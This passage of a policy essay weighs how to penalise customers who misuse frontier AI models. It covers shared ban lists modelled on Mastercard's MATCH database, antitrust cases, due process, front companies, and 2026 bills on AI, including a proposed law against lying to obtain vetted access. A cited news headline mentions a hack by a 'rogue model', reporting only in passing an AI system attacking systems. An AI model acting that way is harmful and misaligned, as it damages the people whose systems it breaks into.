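A customer that Anthropic removes can apply to OpenAI the next day. A ban would be a much more serious penalty if developers shared the names of customers they had removed for misuse. A testing firm built around these models could go out of business if it lost all its suppliers instead of just one.

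Payment companies already do something similar. When a bank stops processing card payments for a merchant because of fraud, it adds the merchant to a Mastercard database called MATCH, which other banks check before accepting a new merchant. Entries last five years. Each bank decides for itself, but many refuse anyone on the list.

Competitors that agree not to deal with someone may violate antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal, largely because the dealer had no chance to respond. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative expelled a member without a hearing, and the Court held that this wasn't automatically illegal. But it said it would be more suspicious of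 a group with market power or control over something competitors need.

A few companies supply the most capable models, so a court might well treat them as such a group. They would be safer if they shared only the facts of each case and decided independently whether to serve the customer. A list that included security companies with competing AI tools would look especially bad to a court.

In a letter published by Rep. Latta's office, lawmakers ask for a review of a related problem, the antitrust, liability and other legal barriers to a coordinated response to flaws found by AI. They don't propose a list of banned customers, but Congress could address the barriers and the list in one law.

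A shared list could also be unfair to customers. The constitutional right to due process protects people from the government, not from private companies, so a customer on the list might have no right to a hearing. Mistakes would also do more damage. If five developers each wrongly ban two different customers a year, ten firms lose one supplier each, but with a shared list each firm could lose all five. Each entry should therefore come with notice, evidence, an appeal to someone outside the developer, and an expiry date.

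A list of company names wouldn't stop a front company, because its owners could register another. Developers would have to list directors and testers too, which would raise harder questions under privacy law, particularly in Europe. Even then, a state-backed group could find new people.

### Penalties set by law

Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to "private fiat", partly because private terms can discourage good-faith research and restrain competition. They also warn policymakers against relying on terms that no court has tested, as some already do. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires developers to attach certain terms when they license their models.

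Statutes have practical advantages against bad actors because they bind people who never signed anything and let a government impose a penalty without proving that the developer lost money. Shavell adds that the threat of prison can influence people who have no assets to lose, though prison is expensive for society.

But breaking into someone's computer is already a crime, and if Nagin is right, longer sentences won't deter many more people. A new law would help more if it covered conduct that existing law may miss, most obviously lying to get vetted access. The federal ban on false statements covers matters within the government's jurisdiction, so it might apply to lies in an application for Anthropic's Specialized Access, which the US government helps review, but it probably doesn't cover a lie told to Anthropic alone.

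Congress considered several AI bills in 2026, but the main ones have other targets:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, is about copying closed models through their outputs. It could put offenders on export blacklists, according to congress.wiki's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which also warns that the bill could chill research and concentrate power in the executive branch.
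- The FRONTIER Act concerns developers. The July text published by Rep. Trahan's office covers the risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous models shut down. Its penalties of up to $20 million per violation would fall on developers, according to Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.
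- A broader AI package that PYMNTS described would raise penalties for fraud and impersonation committed with AI.

None of these provisions specifically punishes a vetted customer for lying on an application or attacking a stranger's network. The Model Theft Act comes closest, because its definition of a closed model refers to access governed by the owner's terms of service. None of the four bills appears to have become law by early December. Export blacklisting could hurt a foreign company that needs American software, even if no US court can collect from it, but it would matter much less to a foreign intelligence service.

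A short statute could make it a crime to lie about identity, ownership or purpose to get access to a hazardous capability. It should cover both the company and the person who signs, and it should exempt honest mistakes and researchers who have permission to test an access program's defenses. Front companies need real people to sign forms and pose as testers. A penalty is more likely to deter these people than others in the criminal group, because some of them live in countries that would prosecute them and they usually earn far less from the scheme than its planners.
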